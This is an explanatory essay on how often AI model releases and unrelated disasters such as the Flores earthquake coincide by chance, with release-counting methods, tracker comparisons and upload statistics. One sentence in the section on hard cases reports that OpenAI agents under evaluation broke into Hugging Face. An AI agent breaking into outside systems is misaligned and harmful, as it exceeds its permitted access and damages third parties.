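# How often AI releases and unrelated disasters fall close together by chance

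## What a chance overlap is, and the argument that they are common

A chance overlap is a sudden disaster that happens within a few days after the release of an AI model or agent product but has no causal link to it. (Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.) For example, on 13 August 2026 Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, which *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes as a "workhorse" model for coding and agents. On the morning of the 15th, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off the island of Flores in Indonesia. It killed at least 111 people and destroyed or damaged about 95,500 buildings, according to *Flores Sea*, an online event record from the British Geological Survey. Large earthquakes come from the movement of tectonic plates, as the seismologist John Cassidy explained in Global News' *Has there been an increase in big earthquakes worldwide this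 year?* (2026), and AI releases do not affect that movement.

Even in this simple case, the number of calendar days between the two events depends on the time zone. Google's post went up at 17:00 UTC on 13 August. The earthquake came at 21:58 UTC on 14 August, according to *M 7.7* (2026), a record from the International Institute of Seismology and Earthquake Engineering. In Flores that was 5:58 a.m. on Saturday the 15th, the time given in Associated Press' *A magnitude 7.7 earthquake strikes off coast of Indonesia, USGS says* (2026). The events were about 29 hours apart, which is one calendar day in UTC and two by local dates.

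Counting overlaps therefore requires a window, the span of days within which a release counts as near. A 7-day window covers the day of the disaster and the six days before it. For the Flores disaster, the window is 9 to 15 August by local date, which includes the release of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Many other model releases also fall close to the earthquake, and any of them could have been paired with it. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* (2026), a website that lists new models by date, has at least one for every day from 9 to 14 August. Excluding duplicate entries for free and batch versions, it lists thirteen models over those six days, from Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and others.

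### Average rates, Poisson processes and clumps

The US Geological Survey expects roughly 16 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide in a year, Global News reported. That is an average rate of about one every 23 days, or about ten by 15 August, 227 days into the year. The Flores earthquake was the eleventh, so 2026 was about average. Cassidy, who took the year as three-quarters gone, compared 11 with an expected 12 and reached the same conclusion.

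An average rate does not determine when events happen. The simplest model of their timing is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. It works much like drawing a ball each morning from a bag of 23, one of them red, and then putting it back. A red ball means a large earthquake that day. Red comes up about 16 times a year, but each draw is independent of the others, so a long run without red does not make red more likely tomorrow. A true Poisson process runs continuously instead of once a day, but that makes little difference here. At this rate, a 30-day month has a 27% chance of no large earthquake, 35% of exactly one, 23% of two and 15% of three or more.

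Events like these cluster by chance. The average gap is 23 days, but very few gaps are close to that length. About 20% last five days or less, and about 13% last more than 46. A year with 16 large earthquakes should contain around three gaps of five days or less. One came in August 2026, when a magnitude 7.4 earthquake hit Colombia on the 10th, five days before the Flores earthquake on the other side of the Pacific. The Poisson process produces pairs like that every year, so this one is not evidence of a trend.

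Some clumps do have a cause. On 24 June a magnitude 7.2 earthquake hit Venezuela's northern coast and a 7.5 followed 39 seconds later, so the two were clearly not independent. Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones*, measured how far large earthquakes depart from the Poisson model. They identified 50 earthquakes from layers of disturbed sediment in a 6,000-year core from Lake Rara in western Nepal, and divided the standard deviation of the gaps between earthquakes by the average gap. That ratio is 1 for a Poisson process, lower for events that recur at regular intervals and higher for events that cluster. They got 0.90, with an uncertainty of about 0.09.

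They also compared the record with 1,000 artificial ones that had the same number of earthquakes at random dates. This second test found some clustering. After an earthquake, the rate at Lake Rara stayed above the random level for about 150 years. In a modern catalogue of the Himalayan region, it stayed high for about 420 days. The Poisson process is thus a good first approximation for large earthquakes, although they do cluster somewhat.

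### Two questions that sound alike

Over a whole year, the share of disasters that came soon after an AI release can be very different from the share of releases that were followed by a disaster. People probably confuse the two because a single pair of events, such as the Gemini 3.7 Flash release and the Flores disaster, counts toward both.

Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, built a statistical method around this distinction. Their own example was floods and epidemics, from a database that covers 1950 to 2009. About 20% of the 1,152 epidemics had a flood in the same country within the month before. About 7% of the 3,468 floods had an epidemic within the month after. In absolute numbers that is some 230 epidemics and some 240 floods, so the two percentages describe much the same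 pairs. They differ because the database holds three times as many floods as epidemics. (Floods, unlike language models, are a plausible cause of the thing that follows them, and Donges and colleagues found more coincidences than random dates would produce.)

They also worked out what chance alone should give. Suppose that *R* releases and *D* disasters fall at random, and independently, over *T* days, and that the window is *w* days long. Any one release has a probability of *w/T* of landing in the window of a given disaster, so it misses with probability 1 − *w/T*. All *R* releases miss with that probability multiplied by itself *R* times. What remains is the chance that at least one lands inside:

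Share of disasters with a recent release = 1 − (1 − *w/T*)^*R*

The same reasoning, starting from a release and looking forward, gives:

Share of releases with a disaster soon after = 1 − (1 − *w/T*)^*D*

The formula for looking back from a disaster doesn't use the number of disasters, and the formula for looking forward from a release doesn't use the number of releases. The table below uses a 7-day window, a 365-day year and invented round numbers for the release counts. The disaster counts are the expected yearly numbers of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more (16) and magnitude 8 or more (1).

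| Releases a year | Disasters a year | Disasters with a recent release | Releases with a disaster soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 62% | 27% |
| 100 | 16 | 86% | 27% |
| 50 | 1 | 62% | 2% |

Doubling the number of releases raises the share of disasters with a recent release from 62% to 86%, but doesn't change the share of releases with a disaster soon after. Counting only the very largest earthquakes cuts the second share from 27% to 2%, but doesn't change the first. So the first share depends on how frequent releases are, and the second on how frequent disasters are. If an AI release came shortly before most of this year's disasters, that is evidence that releases are frequent. It doesn't show that most releases come shortly before a disaster, and still less that releases are dangerous.

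### The law of truly large numbers

The statisticians Diaconis and Mosteller (1989) named the general principle behind these results the law of truly large numbers in *Methods for studying coincidences*. Weisstein, in *Law of Truly Large Numbers*, quotes their statement of it: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." The law is more an observation than a theorem, and it holds because even a rare event becomes likely when it has enough opportunities to happen. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood considered a one-in-a-million event surprising. If each of 250 million people has one opportunity a day for such an event, it happens 250 times a day, or about 91,000 times a year. Weisstein's figure for the United States is close to 100,000.

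Each pair of one release and one disaster is an opportunity for a chance overlap. Fifty releases and 16 large earthquakes in a year make 800 pairs. Each pair has a 1.9% chance of falling close enough together for a 7-day window, so chance should produce about 15 matching pairs that year. Any particular match can still seem surprising because its own probability is so low.

Patterns that are nearly guaranteed in a large sample strike most people as too implausible for chance, so they look for another explanation, according to teaching notes from CHANCE, a university course on probability in the news. Diaconis and Mosteller included that reaction in their definition of a coincidence, which MathWorld's *Coincidence* reproduces: a surprising concurrence of events that seem meaningfully related but have no apparent causal connection. The term "chance overlap" is broader because it also covers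 events whose concurrence surprises nobody.

The law supports only the claim that some disasters will have a release just before them, since one match in a hundred disasters would satisfy it. Showing that most do requires an argument about how releases are spread across the calendar.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Releases are frequent.
2. A window of a few days after each release covers most of the calendar.
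3. Disasters strike independently of releases.
4. Whoever counts the overlaps fixed the window and the release set (the stated list of releases that count) before looking.

Conclusion: most disasters will have a release nearby by chance.

Under a 7-day window, a release on 13 August counts as near any disaster that falls from 13 to 19 August. Each release therefore covers seven days, and coverage is the share of all days covered by at least one release. Frequent releases do not guarantee high coverage, because fifty releases on the same day would cover only one week. The argument therefore needs its second premise as a separate claim.

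If coverage is 80% and the dates of disasters are independent of the dates of releases, each disaster has an 80% chance of falling on a covered day. Over many disasters, about 80% will therefore have a release nearby. Disasters don't have to follow a Poisson process for this to hold. If earthquakes cluster, the expected share is still 80%, although the share in a single year may stray further from it when several disasters fall in the same week.

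Under the fourth premise, 80% is the right number to use. That figure applies to one release set and one window. Someone who tries several of each until something fits is more likely to find an overlap than the coverage of any one combination indicates.

### Which premises depend on definitions

AI releases and disasters are mostly independent of each other. This is a very safe assumption for earthquakes but less obviously safe for cyberattacks, since attackers can use new models too.

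The requirement to fix the release set and window in advance applies however they are defined. Anyone who starts from the Flores earthquake and then picks Gemini 3.7 Flash out of thirteen candidates has broken it.

The claims that releases are frequent and that their windows cover most of the calendar depend almost entirely on what counts as a release and how long the window is. Longer windows and longer lists of releases both cover more days. LMMarketCap lists 32 releases from OpenAI, 18 from Google and 16 from Anthropic in the 180 days to early November 2026, but it includes batch versions of models that already have an entry, so a stricter count would be lower.

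Whether a disaster counts as an overlap can depend on which releases are included. The Flores earthquake is an overlap if only Google's models count, because Gemini 3.7 Flash came out two days before it, but not if only Anthropic's or only OpenAI's do. The tracker's latest Anthropic entry before the earthquake is Claude Opus 5, on 24 July, 22 days earlier, and its latest OpenAI entries are the GPT-5.6 models, on 9 July, 37 days earlier. Somebody also has to decide whether a revision counts as a release, because one of the thirteen models in the Flores window, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, is a dated revision of a model that the tracker first lists on 24 April.

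## What counts as a release, and how often frontier models come out

A release is a dated event that makes a new or changed AI model or agent product available to people outside the developer. The revised DeepSeek V4 Pro counts because it gave outsiders a model they could not use before. A release day is a calendar day with at least one release.

The definition of a release is broad because someone looking for a release near a disaster can pick a minor revision as easily as a flagship model. Counting only flagships would understate how many chance overlaps are possible. Anyone who wants a stricter count can keep the same definition and narrow the set of releases, for example to one lab's flagship models.

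### Hard cases

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and gave selected organizations in its Daybreak program access that day. OpenAI announced, and Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported, that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get the model over the following days. The tracker LMMarketCap dates Astra to 4 September, but under the definition it was released on the 3rd, because the selected organizations were outside OpenAI. The announcement alone would not have counted, since an announcement gives nobody access. The wider rollout doesn't count as a second release because the model was the same.

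Some models never reach the general public. On 30 October OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life-sciences model, to a limited set of approved customers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of the company's notes. This is also a release, but a count of generally available models would exclude it.

Restoring access to an unchanged model is not a release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. The website Claude Marketplaces attributes the suspension to a US export-control directive. The restoration is borderline because the model came back with a new safety measure, which arguably makes it a changed product. Later in July, Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Fable 5 from its $100 and $200 monthly subscriptions (Willison, 2026).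 That decision was more clearly not a release, because subscribers kept a model they already had.

Several variants of a model often come out together. On 9 July OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three tiers, called Sol, Terra and Luna, each with a Pro version. Each of these six models also had a batch version, which is the same model at a lower price for work that can wait, so LMMarketCap has twelve listings for that day. Smaller variants count as releases because each is a new model, but batch versions don't because only the terms of sale differ. The launch therefore counts as six releases and one release day.

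The tracker also lists aliases, such as "GPT Astra Latest", which developers use in their software to get the newest model in a series. Creating an alias doesn't count as a release, but pointing it at a new model or a new snapshot (saved version) does. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI moved its alias "chat-latest" to a new snapshot on 24 June and will keep doing so regularly.

On 1 December, Google began sending requests for the old Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. This gave some customers a different model, but it was not a release because Gemini 3.8 Flash had been available since September.

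Labs disclose other changes only afterwards. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at some settings, one of them by mistake. It explained this in a *Model Release Notes* entry dated 4 February. In June 2025 the company disclosed a new version of o4-mini in the same note that announced its withdrawal, "less than a week" after deploying it. Both changes meet the definition in principle, but only the January one can go on the calendar, because the o4-mini one has no exact date. Any count of releases therefore misses some changes, and nobody outside the labs knows how many.

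A model that only its developer can use is not a release, even if it affects the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the attack embarrassing for the company. A release calendar doesn't include such a model until outsiders get access to it.

### Rival counts

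Nobody appears to keep an official register of AI releases. The available counts come mostly from commercial websites or web scrapers, and the highest is almost 30 times the lowest.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) gives the lowest count. It includes only flagship models and major new versions from five labs, whose annual rates as of June 2026 add up to 17 releases.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) has a broader count of language models from ten labs. It found 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, or one every 4.3 days. Another 55 came out in 2026 by 31 July, a rate of about 94 a year. The count leaves out image, audio and video models, research checkpoints and models adapted from existing ones. Keenable's software generated it automatically from another website's list, and the company does not review such reports.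 No better count of this kind seems to exist, so 84 a year is usable as a rough figure for major language models.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, counted about 20 releases a month from major labs since November 2025, using the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. That is more than twice Keenable's rate for what sounds like the same thing, probably because a testing company has good reason to list each size and setting of a model separately.

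LMMarketCap's count is higher still, at 37 listings in the 30 days to early November. It includes small developers as well as the aliases and batch versions that the definition excludes.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Releases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | Flagships and major versions from five labs | Year to June 2026 | 1.4 |
| Keenable | Language models from ten labs | 2025 | 7 |
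| Keenable | Language models from ten labs | January to July 2026 | 8 |
| Tunguz | Major labs' models in a testing catalogue | November 2025 to August 2026 | About 20 |
| LMMarketCap | All listings from all developers | July to October 2026 | 41 |

These numbers are mostly compatible because they are based on different definitions of "release." Depending on the definition, the same launches may amount to one frontier model every four days or one every three weeks.

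Another approach is to count only the releases that set a record. Keenable also tracked which models took first place in one benchmark index. The average time between new leaders, calculated over the five most recent gaps at each date, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days at the end of 2025, then rose to about 28 days by July 2026.

### What Epoch AI's database can settle

Epoch AI, a research organization, maintains a public database of 3,731 AI models (Epoch AI, *Records*). It is better documented than any of the trackers, but Epoch built it to study trends in AI development, and it is poorly suited to working out which days had a release.

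According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies for the database if it has reliable documentation, includes a learning component and was actually trained. Unreleased models also qualify and have their own category. An entry's date may be that of publication, announcement or release. If Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. A calendar made from these dates would therefore include some release days on which no model was released.

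When a model has several versions, Epoch's database preferentially includes the one that used the most computing power, which lowers its count. The twelve GPT-5.6 listings, for example, could become a single entry. Epoch aims to add the most prominent models within days, but others can take months, so the most recent period looks quieter than it was. The database had 3,545 entries on 13 June 2026 and grew by 186 entries after that, but this growth is not a release rate because Epoch also adds older models.

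Definitions of "frontier" vary. *Records* uses it for models that were in the top five by training compute at release, while Epoch AI's page for exploring the data uses the top ten. Only 138 entries in the whole database carry the label, fewer than LMMarketCap lists for July to October 2026 alone.

Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* turns part of Epoch's data into annual counts. It covers models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. It sorts them by domain, such as language or vision, and a model can belong to several, so adding the domain totals would count some models more than once.

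Epoch AI's data is more useful for checking the pace of benchmark records. Its capabilities index lists OpenAI's o1-mini as the leading reasoning model in September 2024, followed by o1 in December, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 in April. The gaps were 96, 104 and 16 days. This fits Keenable's finding that new leaders were rare in 2024, and it shows that an average is a poor guide to the length of the next gap.

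### Checking the trackers against the labs' own notes

Anthropic's release notes list eleven days with a model launch between 5 February and 7 October 2026, an average gap of 24 days. From July onward, LMMarketCap lists Anthropic's launches on the same dates, but its cadence figure is wrong. It gives Anthropic 16 releases in 180 days, an average gap of nine days, whereas the company's notes for that period list eight launches, an average gap of 19 days. The whole difference comes from LMMarketCap counting batch versions as separate releases.

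The labs' release notes also have gaps. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model as on sale to subscribers and developers. Anthropic announced it on 9 November, but the release notes, which run to 12 November, have no entry for it.

OpenAI's notes are harder to use because Releasebot's copy has gaps. It has nothing between 18 August and 14 October, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers fills some other gaps. It lists two image models released on 4 November and GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, released on 5 November, none of which are in Releasebot's copy.

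Together, these sources show two OpenAI release days from 26 October to 24 November if only new general-purpose models count, and eight if other models and updates count too. The two are for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2. The other six are for the image models, Cyber, Rosalind, an image classifier for approved organizations, a change to GPT-6's tone in ChatGPT, and versions of existing models set up for healthcare. All eight fit the definition, although the healthcare versions are debatable.

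Trackers can give the wrong date for a real launch. Evertune's *AI Model Release Dashboard* dates Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 one day earlier than Anthropic does. According to ScriptByAI, GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April and reached the API, the interface that developers use, on 24 April. LMMarketCap lists only the later date. A one-day error changes the result only if a disaster falls at the edge of the window. Duplicate entries are a bigger problem because they can add release days to the count. Releasebot, for example, lists the launch of GPT-6.2 under both 17 and 18 November.

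DemandSphere, which runs another commercial tracker, found two pricing errors and then checked all 18 of its OpenAI entries against OpenAI's documentation on 30 September. Nine entries were wrong. Not every error concerned a date, but the result is a good reason to treat trackers as leads and to check any release that matters against the developer's own page.

### Why release days are the better unit

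How often releases and disasters overlap by chance depends on how many different days have a release and how those days are spread out. The twelve GPT-5.6 listings share a day, so they add no more coverage than a single listing would.

The number of release days also depends much less on how a tracker treats duplicates than the number of releases does. The table below uses LMMarketCap's listings for four months. "Duplicates" are aliases, batch versions, and free versions of a model that the site also lists separately.

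| Month in 2026 | Listings | Listings without duplicates | Release days | Release days without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 34 | 21 | 13 | 13 |
| August | 36 | 25 | 17 | 15 |
| September | 59 | 39 | 17 | 16 |
| October | 34 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 163 | 113 | 61 | 58 |

Removing the duplicates cuts the number of listings by 31% but the number of release days by only 5%. Busy months also stand out less when measured by release days. September had 74% more listings than October but only 21% more release days. Much of September's surge in listings came on the 22nd, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere all launched models and the tracker added eleven listings.

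In the cleaned-up data, 58 of 123 days (47%) had at least one release. This is the best available figure for all tracked models, but it leaves out releases that the tracker, LMMarketCap, missed. For example, LMMarketCap has no entry for GPT-6 Rosalind on 30 October or for the change to GPT-6 the day before.

Almost all of those 58 days were weekdays. There was a release on 55 of the 88 weekdays (63%), but on only three of the 35 weekend days. Releases therefore do not follow a Poisson process with a constant daily rate, and counting only same-day releases will give very different results for a disaster on a Tuesday and one on a Sunday.

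### Cadence by lab

OpenAI is the busiest lab in LMMarketCap's ranking, with 32 releases in 180 days and an average gap of four days. All 32 listings fall on five days between 9 July and 26 October. The average gap between those days is 27 days. Counting release days for July to October changes the order of the labs:

| Lab | Listings | Release days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32 | 5 |
| Google | 11 | 5 |
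| Anthropic | 10 | 5 |
| Meta | 9 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 5 |
| Zhipu AI | 6 | 4 |

OpenAI had more than three times as many listings as Meta, but fewer release days. No lab in the table had a release even once a week on average, so releases are frequent overall because many developers launch on different days. A single lab can still have a burst of releases. According to Releasebot, Google released new models on seven days between 5 November and 2 December, including three days in a row from 10 to 12 November.

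People disagree about whether the labs are speeding up. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued on 19 June 2026 that if AI can improve itself even in a limited way, labs should release models faster. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts tested the claim on its list of major releases since the start of 2023, which had 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, eight from Google, seven from Meta and five from DeepSeek. Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled, to six, and OpenAI's had more than doubled, to five. Google's had been flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026. DeepSeek's had stayed steady, and Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025.

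SwiftAlerts concluded that the pattern was real but that the cause could equally be more money, better management or a decision to ship more often. The numbers are also so small that a jump could be due to chance. If eight releases fall at random over two years, six or more land in the second year about 14% of the time, which means the yearly count at least triples. With five labs, it would not be surprising for one to show a jump like that by luck.

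Less than three months later, Constellation Research had the opposite impression of OpenAI, writing on 3 September that its release pace had fallen behind its rivals'. GPT-6 Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6, which was a normal gap for the company. The series began with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac, and reached GPT-6 Astra 392 days and seven numbered releases later, an average of 56 days per release. GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 followed after 26 and 49 days, so OpenAI has sped up somewhat since.

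Mollick's claim that no other lab was speeding up no longer holds. In SwiftAlerts' count, Meta went from no frontier releases to seven release days in four months, and Google had a busy November. LMMarketCap's *Model Release Velocity* lists Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Nvidia and Tencent as accelerating, along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

That label is weak evidence, however. LMMarketCap compares each developer's release rate over the last 90 days with its average over the whole catalogue, which seems to be missing many older models. That would make the recent rate look fast. The catalogue has 21 models from the French company Mistral, while Keenable's list has 32 despite covering fewer kinds of model and ending three months earlier. LMMarketCap also gives an average of 11.2 releases a month for the past year, but its own monthly figures average about 26.

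Across the industry, releases became more frequent mostly in 2024 and 2025. Keenable's annual count quadrupled from 2023 to 2025, but its rate for the first seven months of 2026 was only about 12% above the 2025 level. Tunguz found a flat trend from November 2025 to August 2026. Some labs can speed up while the total barely changes, because others slow down or stop. Chance overlaps depend on the total, so it matters little here which labs make the releases.

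### What could thin the calendar

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced two measures that could reduce the company's releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the time would go mainly to security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

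The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, features the training delay, but the release pause affects release dates more in the short run. Starting training six weeks late may delay a model's release by six weeks, whereas the pause holds back models that are otherwise ready. The pause applies only to general release, and a new model that Anthropic gives to a few approved organizations still counts as a release.

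Even if Anthropic stopped releasing models, the number of release days would change little. LMMarketCap lists no other developer's model on four of Anthropic's five release days from July to October, so without Anthropic there would have been 54 release days instead of 58. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Without either company, there would have been 50 release days, a drop of 14%.

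Legislation could do more, because it would affect many labs at once. Amodei's essay proposes a US law with speed limits on AI that improves itself and a mechanism for pacing frontier development. But about 25 of the 58 release days had a model from a Chinese company, and many of the rest had one from a small developer far from the frontier. The June directive against Fable 5 showed that a government can also withdraw a model within days of its launch, but it didn't remove a release day because the launch had already happened.

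Ordinary variation may well be larger than any of these effects. LMMarketCap's monthly totals for 2026 range from 10 in January to 59 in September, although missing older models probably exaggerate the difference. In the 30 days to early November, before Anthropic announced its pause, there were 30% fewer listings than in the previous 30 days. The pause doesn't apply to uploads on Hugging Face or new versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both of which come out far more often than frontier models.

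## How often open-weight models and agent products are updated

Hugging Face gained about 2,500 public model repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026. A repository is an online folder that usually holds one model. At that rate, the site adds more models in two hours than LMMarketCap listed from July to October.

Most of these uploads are open-weight models or variations on them. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often many billions of them. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The usual definition of open-source AI is stricter and also requires information about the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the required information.

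One open-weight model can lead to thousands of uploads. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and sometimes publish several. GigaAI released Giga-World-1 on 1 July as a bundle of checkpoints, according to *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a tally of notable releases on Hugging Face. Other people then train a released model further on their own data, producing fine-tuned derivatives.

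People also make quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. Prism ML's Bonsai-27B, released on 4 July, uses just over one bit per weight and takes up 3.9 gigabytes. It keeps about 90% of the full-precision model's benchmark scores.

Uploading a fine-tuned derivative counts as a release because it gives outsiders a changed model. A quantized copy also counts, because rounding the weights slightly changes the model's answers and lets it run on machines too small for the original. This case is less clear-cut, since people could already download the original weights. Uploading identical files again doesn't count.

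Counting repositories can miss releases, because a developer can put new weights into an existing repository.

### From 2,500 a day to one every two days

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), published on 14 August, is the main source on the volume of uploads. The number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the 212 days from January to July, according to The AI Wire's summary of that report, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). This is a net increase of about 2,500 a day, so people uploaded more than that if they also deleted repositories.

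Many uploads are derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as counting 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day throughout the seven months. Hugging Face's next report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), followed on 30 November. By then there were more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to a Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). That fits the earlier rate, which would have added 22,000 to 26,000 in four months.

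Alibaba itself claimed a much higher figure in August, more than 300,000 derivatives, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. It presumably also counts derivatives on other sites or uses a looser definition.

Stricter lists are much shorter:

| What counts | Period in 2026 | New per day |
|---|---|---|
| All public model repositories on Hugging Face | January to July | 2,500 |
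| Qwen derivatives | January to July | 180–210 |
| Scientific models | 1 January to 20 November | 46 |
| Nvidia's open models | January to July | About 1 |
| Notable releases on Hugging Face | 16 June to 14 July | 0.5 |
| Language models from ten labs (Keenable) | January to July | 0.26 |

Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 open models in this period, more than any other organization. Many are existing models they adapted to run well on their own chips, so a list of new frontier models would leave most of them out.

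*Four weeks of open weights* found fifteen notable releases in 29 days, so at most 52% of those days had one. That is close to the 47% of days on which LMMarketCap listed at least one release, although the two lists use different standards.

Other curated lists give totals instead of rates. The ATOM Project, which measures adoption of open models, follows about 1,500 mainline models, meaning those released by labs and not the community's copies. That is about one for every 2,000 repositories on Hugging Face. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* is more selective, with 817 models from 270 organizations. Both totals built up over years, so treating either as a single year's releases would overstate the pace. Interconnects' *Open Models Dashboard* provides daily updates to the download figures for the models it tracks.

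The number of releases counted near a disaster depends heavily on the list used. LMMarketCap listed thirteen models in the 7 days before the Flores earthquake. At its average rate, Hugging Face would have gained about 17,500 model repositories in that week, including some 1,300 Qwen derivatives. If every upload counts as a release, every day is a release day, so every disaster will have a release within days of it and the match carries no information.

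About one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September came from a client that identified itself as an AI agent, 凤凰网科技 reported. The site gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of the year, including datasets and small hosted apps as well as models. If September was an average month, agents were creating more than 900 repositories a day. That number could grow quickly even if no lab trained a new model.

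### Most uploads find no users

One remedy is to count only the models that people use. About 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

This imbalance already existed when the site was about an eighth of its present size. *The AI Community Building the Future?* analyzed 348,181 model repositories at that time and found that more than 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads.

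Counting only the most popular 1.5% of models still leaves about 44,000 repositories. If new uploads became popular at the same rate as older ones, about 38 of the 2,500 uploaded each day would eventually join that group, so every day would still be a release day. A list would have to be far stricter, closer to the fifteen notable releases in four weeks, to leave any days without a release.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into numbers that a search program can compare, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It had 5,156 likes, or about one for every 300,000 downloads. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 had about one like for every 60 downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), another Chinese account of the August report. Most of the small model's roughly seven million daily downloads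 probably came from automated systems that fetch the same files again whenever they restart.

Sources may count downloads differently. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. That is only about 40% more than a single model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had in seven months of 2026. Downloads have grown, but the two totals are close enough to suggest that the study filtered or counted downloads differently.

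### An upload date says little about first use

None of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in 2026 came out that year, and thirteen of them date from 2022. Only one model was in the top 25 by both downloads and likes. New models get likes in the weeks after release, while small, stable models build up downloads over years. Most software that relies on open models did not change on the day of a recent release.

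A model's release date is a reasonable guide to when people started using it only if downloads began soon afterwards. Baidu's Unlimited-OCR, which reads text from images of documents, came out on 19 June and had 1.85 million downloads by mid-July. *Artifacts Hub* lists LLaDA2.2-mini as released on 5 September but had recorded no downloads for it when the index was last updated.

For large models, the release date that matters to many users is that of a smaller copy. Tencent released Hy3, which has 299 billion weights, on 2 July. Official quantized copies followed within eleven days in GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines. If the copies came out as late as 13 July, a disaster that day would be within 7 days of their release but not of the original's.

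Quantized copies can also be downloaded more often than the original. DeepReinforce's Ornith-1.0-35B, a coding model released on 21 June, had 1.14 million downloads from its main repository by mid-July, while its repository of quantized copies in GGUF format had 1.79 million. Most quantized copies come from outsiders. Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models on Hugging Face, so someone who relies on the lab's announcements would miss nearly all of them.

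An upload date still marks the earliest time anyone outside the developer could have used a model, unless the model leaked. The date does not show whether anyone was using the model a week later.

### Claude Code's changelog

Agent products change even more regularly than models do. In *Claude Code Release Pulse*, Alejandro AR (2026) counted every version in Claude Code's changelog, a dated list of what each new version changes. The changelog had 385 versions from 2 April 2025 to 3 September 2026, released on 258 of the 520 days.

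Seventeen of the 385 versions came out before their listed date, because Anthropic started the changelog on 2 April 2025 and gave that date to all seventeen. Without them, there are 368 versions released on 257 days, which is still almost exactly half of all days. This one coding agent has about as many release days as all the model developers that LMMarketCap tracks combined.

Apart from the seventeen backfilled versions, ten versions came out in April 2025, compared with 28 in August 2026, so by this comparison the monthly pace has nearly tripled. AR thought it had barely changed, but counted the backfilled versions, which brought the April figure to 27.

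The versions have grown, as AR said, from about two lines of changes each in April 2025 (56 in total) to about 26 each in August 2026 (735 in total).

Most new versions come out on weekdays. The table leaves out 2 April 2025.

| Day | Days in the period | Days with a new version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday | 371 | 224 | 60% |
| Saturday | 74 | 27 | 36% |
| Sunday | 74 | 6 | 8% |

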